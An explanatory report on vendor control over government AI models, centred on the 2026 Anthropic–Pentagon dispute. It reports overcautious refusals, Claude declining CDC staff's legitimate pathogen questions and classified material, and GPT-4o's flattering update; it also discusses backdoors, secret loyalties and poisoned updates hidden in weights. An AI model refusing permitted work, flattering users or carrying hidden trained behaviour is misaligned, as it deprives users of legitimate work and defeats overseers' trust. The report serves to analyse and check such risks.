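# Vendor control over AI models used by governments: backdoors, kill switches and how to check for them

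## What a government buys when it buys an AI model

Governments buy large language models from a small number of private companies. These models are AI systems that produce text, computer code and other output in response to written requests. The company that trained a model is its vendor. The vendor usually keeps the file of learned numbers that determines how the model behaves, trains every new version, and knows more about the product than the customer does. Vendor control is the power this gives the company over a system the government relies on. The vendor may restrict what the model will do, alter it or withdraw it, and may have built in something the customer cannot see.

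The fullest public record on the subject comes from a dispute between Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits on military use of Claude. The Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, arguing in part that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during operations. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a California court struck down one designation in August and an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other in September. Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full appeals court was still pending on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing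 Bid* (2026).

### How far governments rely on these models

The largest numbers come from Pentagon officials' conference remarks, so they are approximate. In December 2025 the Department opened GenAI.mil, an internal platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). He said there were roughly 80,000 users when the second Trump administration took office. A day later the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million people a week (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). The two officials' figures conflict, because a weekly count cannot exceed the total who have ever used the platform.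 GenAI.mil offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Mazol said the Department would also put such models on its secret and top-secret networks.

Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four companies signed agreements with the Department in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. By May 2026, eight companies, not including Anthropic, had agreements covering classified systems.

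Civilian agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 use cases. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. The percentages differ because GovExec uses a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' percentage implies a total of about 2,130.

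Some of the growth reflects changes in reporting. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, whether better reporting or new uses explained it, she said, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA had gone from about 18 entries to 425. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 entries had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Not every entry involves a language model. Microsoft's Copilot assistant appears in 102 and Claude in 25, though a single entry can cover the staff of a whole department. The best series for generative AI alone is older. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, found 32 use cases at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later.

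Head counts and use cases measure adoption, but dependence has more to do with how long it would take to stop using a vendor's products. One official figure comes from March 2026, when the Department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems and allowed 180 days to do it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

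### Weights, training and running a model

A language model is a very long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer splits the user's request into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic in which the weights act as multipliers. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The computer picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

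Training gives the weights their values. They start out random. The vendor's computers take a passage from the training data, calculate the model's prediction for each next token, and measure the error, L. They then shift every weight w slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

w (new) = w (old) − η × ∂L/∂w

The last term is the rate at which the error changes as that one weight changes, and η is a small step size. The computers repeat this over trillions of tokens. In a second stage, post-training, the vendor adjusts the weights further using smaller sets of chosen examples and rated answers. The model acquires its habit of following instructions, its tone, and its tendency to decline certain requests mostly in this stage.

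The weights stop changing when training ends, so a deployed copy does not learn from the requests it processes unless someone trains it further. The weights are stored in a fairly portable file. A model with 13 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The largest commercial models are bigger, but anyone who can read the file can still copy it.

An auditor who wants to know whether a payroll program treats one office differently from the rest can search the source code for the office's name and follow the instructions that use it. A file of weights can't be searched this way. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy paper on tampering with AI systems, attribute the difference to training. Developers write a conventional program's rules, whereas a model picks up patterns from its training data, so a malicious training example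 leaves no altered line of code for a security tool to flag. Each behaviour also depends on many weights, which in turn contribute to many other behaviours. According to Brookings, administrators can trace an odd result from a database query step by step but may be unable to explain, or even reproduce, an AI system's suggestion to deny someone a benefit.

Ordinary software can also be hard to check. Buyers often receive only machine code, and programmers have hidden malicious lines in source code that anyone could read. Researchers who hold a model's weights can also study its internal computations and learn things they could not learn from its answers alone. Still, nobody has a reliable way to determine from a model's weights what it will do.

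That is true for the vendor too. Models can give responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, which neither side disputed in the California case. The vendor has the training data, the intermediate versions and its own test results, and the customer usually has none of these. But even a willing vendor couldn't hand over a readable specification of the finished model, because it doesn't have one.

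### From training data to the government user

The chain begins with data, much of which is public text and code. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker can plant material on public sites without entering the vendor's systems, though the material may not survive filtering. Post-training data are mostly private, and tampering with them generally requires an insider.

The vendor turns the data into weights. A cloud provider often supplies the computers that run the finished model, and a contractor may build the model into a larger product, such as software for intelligence analysis. The government user is at the end of this chain. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed civilian use cases for which agencies disclosed the origin.

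The Department's use of Claude had all of these links. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. It was these partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms on what a customer may not do with the model. An official at the end of such a chain can therefore work under a vendor's terms without having negotiated them, and may have to go through two other companies to get a fault corrected.

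### Four ways to deploy a model

A vendor's control after the sale depends largely on whose computers hold the weights. Under hosted access, the weights are on the vendor's computers, and every request passes through those computers. The customer also gets any standing instructions and filters the vendor puts around the model, which the vendor can change without retraining it. The commercial version of Claude, for example, has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and in some cases intervene.

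In the second arrangement, a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs the model in its own data centres and sells access. The vendor supplies the weights but does not operate the service. The agreement between the two companies determines how much the vendor learns about the requests sent to the model.

An isolated deployment puts a copy of the model on a network that the vendor cannot reach, such as a classified cloud. Anthropic submitted detailed evidence about this kind of deployment to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the government did not rebut it. By Anthropic's account, its role ends when it provides the model. It cannot see the Department's requests, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed copy. It can change the model only by supplying a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Department test before operational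 use. Claude Gov includes a monitoring component that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the component cannot affect the model's behaviour.

Finally, the customer may hold the weights itself, either under a licence or because the developer has published them for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done. The customer then needs its own computers and skilled staff, but it can retrain the model or keep an old version running for as long as it likes.

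| Arrangement | Who can see requests | Who can change the model | Who can stop it | Who can copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Customer and vendor | Vendor, at any time | Vendor | Vendor |
| Commercial cloud run by a third party | Customer; cloud provider, technically; vendor if the provider shares data | Cloud provider, using versions from the vendor | Cloud provider; vendor, by ending its agreement with the provider | Vendor and cloud provider |
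| Isolated deployment | Customer and whoever runs the network for it | Customer or its contractor, by installing a replacement from the vendor | Customer or network operator | Vendor, from its own original; network operator |
| Weights held by the customer | Customer | Customer, by further training | Customer | Customer, within its licence; anyone, if the weights are public |

Only the row on isolated deployment rests on evidence from a court case, which concerns one vendor and one customer. The other rows follow from who operates the machines. They describe what each party is able to do, though a contract may forbid some of it. For instance, a vendor that hosts a model can promise to keep no record of requests, but the customer has to trust the vendor to keep that promise.

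### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security specialists usually sort such worries into three categories. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means that they work when needed. Banerjee and Aarne apply all three to AI. Confidentiality then covers the weights, the training data, and what users type and receive. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the data or the computing infrastructure, and availability means that the service is reliable.

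A kill switch is any way a vendor could remotely stop a model in use, and it threatens availability. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions known to whoever planted it, and it threatens integrity. A vendor that reads a ministry's requests threatens confidentiality, even if the model works perfectly.

Banerjee and Aarne consider availability well protected, since vendors lose revenue and customers when they have outages. This is a good argument about accidents, but it is weaker when a vendor has fallen out with a single customer, or when its own government orders it to stop serving a foreign customer, because the vendor may then accept the loss or have no choice. Their definition of integrity also has a gap. It rules out "secret or unauthorized modifications", which doesn't cover changes that a vendor makes openly to its own product, even if they suit the customer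 badly.

### Four channels of control

The most visible channel is the declared restriction, which may be a usage policy or a trained refusal, meaning a learned tendency to decline certain tasks that the vendor acknowledges. When the model runs on an isolated network, the vendor cannot directly see whether users follow the policy, but a trained refusal is part of the model's weights and moves with them.

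A vendor's ability to cut off a government depends much more on where the model runs. If the vendor hosts the model, it can close the government's account. If Anthropic's evidence holds generally, a vendor has no comparable way to shut off a copy on an isolated network. It can still decline to supply the next version, and AI advances so quickly that an old model loses value within months.

A vendor that hosts a model can replace it overnight without changing the product's name. On an isolated network, the customer must install the new version and can test it first, but a customer that always wants the latest model will keep accepting new files from the same source. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the appeals court found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could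 in theory push updates.

Hidden behaviour needs no outside connection, because training puts it in the model's weights. It is present even when the model runs on a classified network or the customer owns the file outright. It may be a backdoor or a secret loyalty, which is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of some person or organisation. Someone other than the vendor may have planted it. Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely attackers, and they also point to executives of AI companies, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. A customer cannot tell from the delivered file whether the vendor planted a backdoor or was itself the victim of one, because the file would be the same in either case.

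## Restrictions the vendor declares openly

A vendor can openly limit what a government does with its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes the model's responses, monitoring that can intervene during use, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov has only some of these protections. Anthropic and the Department fought over the usage policy, the only layer that has no technical effect on the model.

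### Trained refusals, monitoring and usage policy

A vendor trains a model to refuse certain requests by including examples of those requests, paired with refusals, in its post-training data. The model then becomes more likely to refuse those requests and similar ones. Because it learns this tendency from examples, without a written definition of what counts as similar, it will sometimes refuse a harmless request and sometimes answer one the vendor meant to exclude.

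Standard Claude may decline to work with classified material, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeal. This refusal is sensible in a public product, since a member of the public who pastes in a classified document probably shouldn't have it. But intelligence analysts work with such documents routinely, so Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle them better.

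Monitoring happens while the model is running. The commercial safeguards can intervene, but the Claude Gov monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. By January 2026 the Department's version had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy and permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

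| Layer | When it operates | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Anthropic builds them in before delivery | May decline classified material, among other things | Training for better handling of classified material |
| Monitoring | During use | Detects activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene |
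| Usage policy | Through the contract | More restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but always the two disputed bans |

The policy would not have stopped Claude Gov from helping an officer with a forbidden task, and Anthropic would have learned of the request only if someone had told it. Whether the model would have refused depends on its training, and the court's description of Claude Gov mentions no refusal specific to the two banned uses. Anthropic acknowledges that, before deployment, it can influence how its models behave for the Department.

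### The refusals at the CDC

Government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, where the commercial version of Claude refused some of the staff's prompts. The district court attributed the refusals to the agency's use of that version instead of one tailored to government work. Public health staff need to ask detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, and a model that can't check who is asking may mistake such a question for a request for help with a weapon. This probably explains the refusals, though the court made no such finding.

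According to Anthropic's evidence, once the company learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. An email in the court record describes the issue as "almost resolved". The court found no sign that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

The incident is therefore almost worthless as evidence of sabotage. It better supports a more modest complaint, that the CDC learned what the model would refuse by running into refusals during legitimate work, and needed the vendor's help to get past them.

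### From "all lawful uses" to the designation

The Department had tolerated both bans for some time. While the bans were in force, its security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department now wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

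From 4 December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, traded arguments and draft wording by email. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in every Department contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would from then on have been an exception to a rule for all vendors. *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes at length a speech from that month in which Hegseth said the Department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

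Amodei sent Michael a detailed defence of the restrictions on 15 January. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Department's conduct of operations. In their emails, Michael rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, The Next Web (2026) reports, and Amodei objected that US law does permit some domestic surveillance, so the Department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". By then both sides were also making their case in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on the abuse of AI by democracies, and gave a newspaper interview on the subject in February.

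Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The only account of the meeting in the court order comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners and other agencies, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which could let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

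Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to help the Department move to another provider without disrupting its operations. He also called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that the company was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to security. They aren't quite contradictory, since an unreliable supplier is more dangerous when the customer depends on it heavily. But it is hard to see why anyone who really suspected a company of sabotage would force it to keep supplying the product.

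At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and other agencies already using it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. The government's central personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and other agencies followed within days.

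The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum from Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designations under Section 3252 and Section 4713 on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designations later that day.

### The "approval role" and the questioned operation

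Michael's memorandum contained technical allegations about what Anthropic could do to a deployed model and described the company's conduct. Two of its claims concern how an open restriction might work during an operation.

Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a sworn declaration of 24 March, he said he meant a meeting on 4 December. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Anthropic denies ever saying it wanted such a role. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy, and read Michael's declaration as describing an offer to allow exceptions.

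Both sides may be describing the same offer. Anthropic saw an exception as a concession because it would have loosened a ban, but an officer who needed one during an attack would have had to call the company and wait for an answer. That would have given Anthropic an approval role, though only over uses that the contract already forbade. Both sides also had financial interests in the dispute. Amodei's company stood to lose the business, and Michael held stock in its competitor xAI, according to financial disclosures reported by The Next Web.

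The other claim was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations, although the existing contract clearly permitted that use. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said the claim came from a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company that supplies the Department with operational software. The record before the district court did not show whether the executive was asking if Claude could do the job, if the use was legal or moral, or something else. Michael did not name any step that Anthropic took to stop the use. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Department, before the designation, that the company had no objection to the use.

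The order does not name the operation in its account of the incident. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told Hendrix that the whole dispute grew out of Claude's reported use in the US operation that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. That can't be the full story, because the Department had been demanding "all lawful uses" since the autumn. The remark is weak evidence that a vendor would interfere, because its meaning is unknown and it was followed by no action and then a disavowal. It does show why the Department might worry, since an executive's doubts had reached it through another contractor during an operation.

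### Who should set the limits

The Department argues first that elected officials answer to voters and act within legal limits set by Congress and the courts, while a vendor's usage policy adds another limit that no voter or legislator approved. After the appeals court ruled for the government, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reports. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael as saying that a company can't sell AI to the Department and then not let it "do Department of War things".

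This argument holds whether or not Anthropic's two bans are wise. If the Department accepts them, it has no principled reason to reject the next vendor's list, and another company's executives might object to a particular war or ally. Officers would then have to remember which model they could use for which task. Michael told Fortune (2026) that he wanted all the vendors on identical terms because he needed redundancy, meaning models that can replace one another. He also said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the Department, which made its terms harder to ignore than those of a minor supplier.

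Armed forces also need tools that work when needed. The appeals court's majority accepted this part of the case. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks that the Department considered necessary and authorised by contract.

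Anthropic can reply to the argument from authority that it never claimed to command anyone. It accepted that the Department makes military decisions and may choose its vendors, and it offered to leave. A company that declines to sell for a certain purpose has no veto over a customer that can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said there were many other vendors. This reply holds only to the extent that the customer can actually switch. The Department allowed months to remove Anthropic's products, and for at least part of that time a restriction would constrain it much as a veto would.

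"Lawful" is also a less firm limit than it sounds, because the Department's own lawyers first decide what is lawful and outsiders can seldom challenge a classified programme. Toh doubted that the disputed uses were lawful. If they are unlawful, "all lawful uses" already excludes them, and the two bans only add a second promise not to break the law. The Department's complaint has more substance if the uses are lawful, because the bans then forbid something the law allows.

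The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Amodei said he knew of no case in which the bans had obstructed a military operation. So in early 2026 the bans were apparently not hindering the Department's work, and it was objecting to them on principle. Anthropic could answer that intentions change when the people in charge do, which is the usual reason for putting a promise into a contract.

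Anthropic makes two independent arguments for its restrictions. Its argument about autonomous weapons concerns reliability. Amodei defends partly autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, and he allows that fully autonomous ones, which select and engage targets with no human involved, may prove critical to national defence. He objects that today's models make too many mistakes for the task, and that these mistakes could kill American troops or civilians. He says that Anthropic offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable and that the Department did not accept.

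The maker has an advantage because it has seen the model fail in training and in its own tests, but this knowledge supports a warning more readily than a ban. The Department runs its own tests, knows the conditions of combat far better than Anthropic does, and routinely decides how much risk to accept from imperfect equipment. The reliability argument does justify a company's refusal to take part in a use that it expects to kill people by mistake. Amodei's own reasoning implies that this refusal should end once the models are reliable enough.

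Anthropic's main argument about surveillance is that, with AI, permission to do whatever is lawful would cover a kind of surveillance that legislators never considered. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The labour of piecing such records together by hand used to protect most people. Amodei argues that AI removes this protection because it can assemble the records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Anthropic also made a narrower technical claim in the negotiations, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

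The point about the law is a persuasive reason for Congress to act, but a less persuasive one for a company to fill the gap, since Anthropic has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should have. Its ban is also a weak protection, because the Department can give the same work to a vendor without one. Still, the concern was not limited to Anthropic, as Fortune reports that a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI resigned in early March over the same two issues.

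### Open limits and hidden ones

A customer that can read a restriction can object to it before signing, give the excluded work to another vendor, or end the relationship, as the Department did. A customer can't respond in these ways to a hidden control, because it doesn't know the control exists. The district court relied on this difference when it held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and does not cover open positions on contract terms.

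Anthropic argues that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's terms and then secretly subverted the model. This is a reasonable account of how saboteurs behave, but it can't show that a model hasn't been subverted, since a vendor could openly object to two uses and still conceal something else. The government argued the opposite, that Anthropic's public hostility made sabotage more likely. The district court found no articulable basis for that suspicion.

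Trained refusals are hard to place in this division because the vendor can announce that they exist but can't supply a complete list. The appeals court's majority held that training such restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating the product under Section 4713, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

For a commander, even a small rate of mistaken refusals adds up. Suppose a model wrongly declines one legitimate request in a thousand, and a planning system sends it 500 requests during an operation. If each refusal is independent of the others, the probability of at least one is

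1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

These numbers are illustrative, and the assumption that refusals are independent is optimistic. Refusals probably cluster around sensitive subjects such as weapons and disease, so a low refusal rate on office work would be a poor guide to the rate during a night of air strikes. Testing with realistic military prompts reduces the uncertainty, but it can't cover every request an operation will produce.

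The usage policy leaves a different kind of doubt, because its terms are imprecise. A drone might lose its radio link and finish an attack on a target that a person chose, or an analyst might search purchased location data for a few hundred names. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the first is lethal autonomous warfare and the second is mass surveillance, and the contractor that accepted the policy on the Department's behalf may have its own interpretation. Claude Gov would keep working in the meantime, because the policy can't switch it off. The commander would find out later whether the vendor considered the use a breach, perhaps when the Department asked for the next model.

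## Switching off or changing a model after delivery

A usage policy can't stop a running model, but the vendor may be able to stop or change it by closing an account, retiring the model, changing the instructions or filters around it, letting a licence lapse, ending support or supplying a new version. If the vendor hosts the model, most of these measures take effect at once. Anthropic says that on an isolated network, the vendor can change the model only by supplying a new version, which the customer has to install.

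### The routes in each arrangement

A customer of a hosted model sends an access key with every request, and the vendor's servers check the key before they run the model. To suspend the account, the vendor cancels the key. The next request returns an error, and any of the customer's work that depends on the model stops.

Withdrawing a model affects all its users. Vendors retire old versions because each one uses expensive computers. A customer may get months of notice but still has to repeat its tests on the replacement, since two versions can answer the same request differently.

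A vendor can also change the system instructions or filters around a model without changing its weights. System instructions are text that the vendor's servers put before each user's request, for example to set the model's tone or rule out a subject. Because the model processes this text with every request, an edit can change its behaviour from the next request onwards. A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Customers often can't see the instructions or the filters.

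When a licence expires, the customer loses the legal right to use the weights, but they may still run. A vendor could enforce the expiry by having the software that loads the model check the date. This would work even on a classified network, because a computer's clock runs without an outside connection. The check would be ordinary code, though, so the customer or its cloud provider could look for it. Files that a vendor ships with the weights can also alter how a model behaves.

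Ending support is slower. The model keeps running, but nobody at the vendor helps with faults, and the customer gets no further versions.

| Route | Hosted access | Commercial cloud run by a third party | Isolated deployment | Weights held by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | Vendor, at once | Cloud provider, at once | Network operator only | No account to suspend |
| Withdrawing the model | Vendor | Cloud provider, or vendor through its agreement with the provider | Customer or network operator | Customer only |
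| Changing instructions or filters | Vendor, possibly without notice | Cloud provider | Customer or its contractor | Customer |
| Licence expiry | Access ends | Access ends if the provider loses its rights | Legal effect; technical effect only if the software checks | Same as for an isolated deployment |
| Ending support | Amounts to withdrawal | Faults go unrepaired | Faults go unrepaired | Customer makes its own repairs |
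| Supplying a new version | Vendor installs it | Cloud provider installs it | Customer tests it and decides | Customer decides |

A government can have several of these arrangements with the same vendor. The Department ran Claude Gov on national-security systems while the CDC used the commercial version, so an assurance about one did not cover the other.

### Changes to hosted models

Vendors have changed hosted models through both their instructions and their weights. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X who had asked about other subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become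 too flattering.

Neither incident was an attack on a government, but in both the product's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, and ordinary users could not go back to the old version until the vendor restored it. The Grok incident also shows that people other than a company's leaders can use the company's control over a model. If an agency relies on a hosted model to summarise reports or screen applications, either kind of change could make this week's results inconsistent with last week's. The agency would notice only if it regularly sent the model the same test questions and compared the answers.

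### Cutting customers off

Anthropic has cut off paying customers. It says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by barring firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude, and that the Department had designated some of them as Chinese military companies. The decision weakens the argument that vendors will keep a service running because they need the money. But it is poor evidence that Anthropic would cut off the US government, since the company presented the move as a sacrifice for American security.

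In late February 2026, the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Although the vendor did not withdraw the model, the speed of the removal gives a fair idea of what a vendor's withdrawal would look like. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced that USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, would immediately suspend all Anthropic models. That decision removed Claude from every agency that reached it through USAi. Leaders at Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks for all the department's users. The Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the following week.

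On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This work would have been more useful before the order.

Replacing the model was easier for some users than for others. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that other companies would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The difficulty probably depends on how much a company has built around one model. A product that sends plain questions to a model and shows the answers to a person can often switch to another model. But engineers have to rebuild and retest any parts that rely on the way a particular model uses tools or formats its output.

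The Department did not want an immediate cut-off for itself. In his public directive of 27 February, Hegseth said that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months, and President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. In its emergency motion, Anthropic said this demand contradicted the ban on other contractors' use of Claude, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An ordinary explanation is that removing a tool from working systems overnight can also do damage. Still, the Department was willing to run the model for up to half a year, though it would soon claim that the vendor could disable it in the middle of an operation.

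### What Michael alleged

That claim comes from Emil Michael's memorandum of 2 March, which the district court identified as the only analysis behind the designation under Section 3252. Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the Department had crossed its red lines.

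To shut off a running copy of a model, a vendor needs a way to reach it, such as a network connection, a remote administrator's account, or software on the customer's side that responds to an outside signal. To change the model's behaviour during an operation, the vendor must also be able to replace the weights or edit the instructions. The district court found no description of any such means, even in general terms, in the administrative record, the documents the Department submitted to justify its decision.

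Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. A deployed model's weights don't change by themselves, so new data could affect them only if Anthropic trained a new version and the Department installed it.

Engineers use a similar term, "drift", for a real problem in which a model loses accuracy because the world has changed and the model has not. A model trained before a new missile enters service may misidentify that missile in reports, and its answers about an army's structure get worse as the army reorganises. This happens without any action by the vendor, and newer versions of the model are one of the main remedies. The memorandum therefore blamed Anthropic's updates for a kind of decline that is more likely without them.

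Finally, Michael wrote that the Department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". "Backdoor" here can mean a way for Anthropic to reach the deployed model, which is mostly how the court treated it, or behaviour that the vendor has trained into the weights, which requires no access after delivery. Evidence that Anthropic has no connection to the Department's network addresses only the first meaning.

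The memorandum had described what Anthropic could do, but in his sworn declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude, or even shut off the Department's use of it, before or during a military operation. In the same paragraph, he described an Anthropic executive's remark to another contractor about a military use of Claude. That remark led to no action and is thin support for a prediction of sabotage.

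### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic says a delivered model is static and beyond its reach, based on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. This declaration is the company's main technical evidence, and its chief science officer submitted another. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company also denied having any kind of "kill switch" in its filing to the appeals court in Washington.

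He also described how a new version reaches users. Anthropic has to replace the whole Claude model, whereas conventional software often receives small patches that change a few files. Before the new model is approved, the cloud providers and the Department test it with prompts that imitate its real uses, and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

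This procedure lets the Department veto any change to the weights, which is a strong protection against interference after delivery. Anthropic would therefore have to plan any interference before the Department's evaluators saw the model.

The cloud providers may not be fully independent third parties. Anthropic disclosed to the appeals court that two of them, Google and Amazon Web Services, each own at least 10% of its stock. If either tested a Claude model for the Department, it would be testing the product of a company it partly owns. That is a reason for the Department to put more weight on its own evaluations, though it doesn't make the providers' tests unreliable. A provider would also risk its own government business by passing a bad model.

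All the evidence about access comes from the vendor, and no outsider has publicly inspected the deployment, which runs partly on classified networks. But the government was unusually well placed to contradict that evidence, because the Department and its contractors operate the systems. They could have produced a network log, an administrator's account or an engineer who had seen a remote connection, but they did not. The government even relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in one of its arguments. Michael's second declaration mentioned an audit of the existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

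The government's silence is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had no live control over Claude Gov on the Department's systems in early 2026. It is not evidence about other vendors, or about a later deployment with different software around the model. A government that wanted the same assurance elsewhere would have to inspect the new deployment, because whether a vendor has a connection to the model depends on the particular network and its configuration.

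### From live shut-off to poisoned updates

In his next declaration, dated 24 March, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. In the section on Anthropic's access to and control over Claude, he discussed only the risk in model updates. By the time both sides asked the district court for a final decision, government lawyers were calling the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had deliberately corrupted. They wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

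Michael's memorandum had already raised the concern about updates, mentioning that an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" could introduce flaws that are hard to detect. This concern was at first secondary to the scenario of a vendor switching off Claude in battle, but it became the officials' whole technical case once that scenario was no longer supported. The district court treated the change as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. Another possible explanation is that officials had misunderstood the deployment and corrected themselves when they learned more, which would mean they made a grave allegation before checking how their own systems worked.

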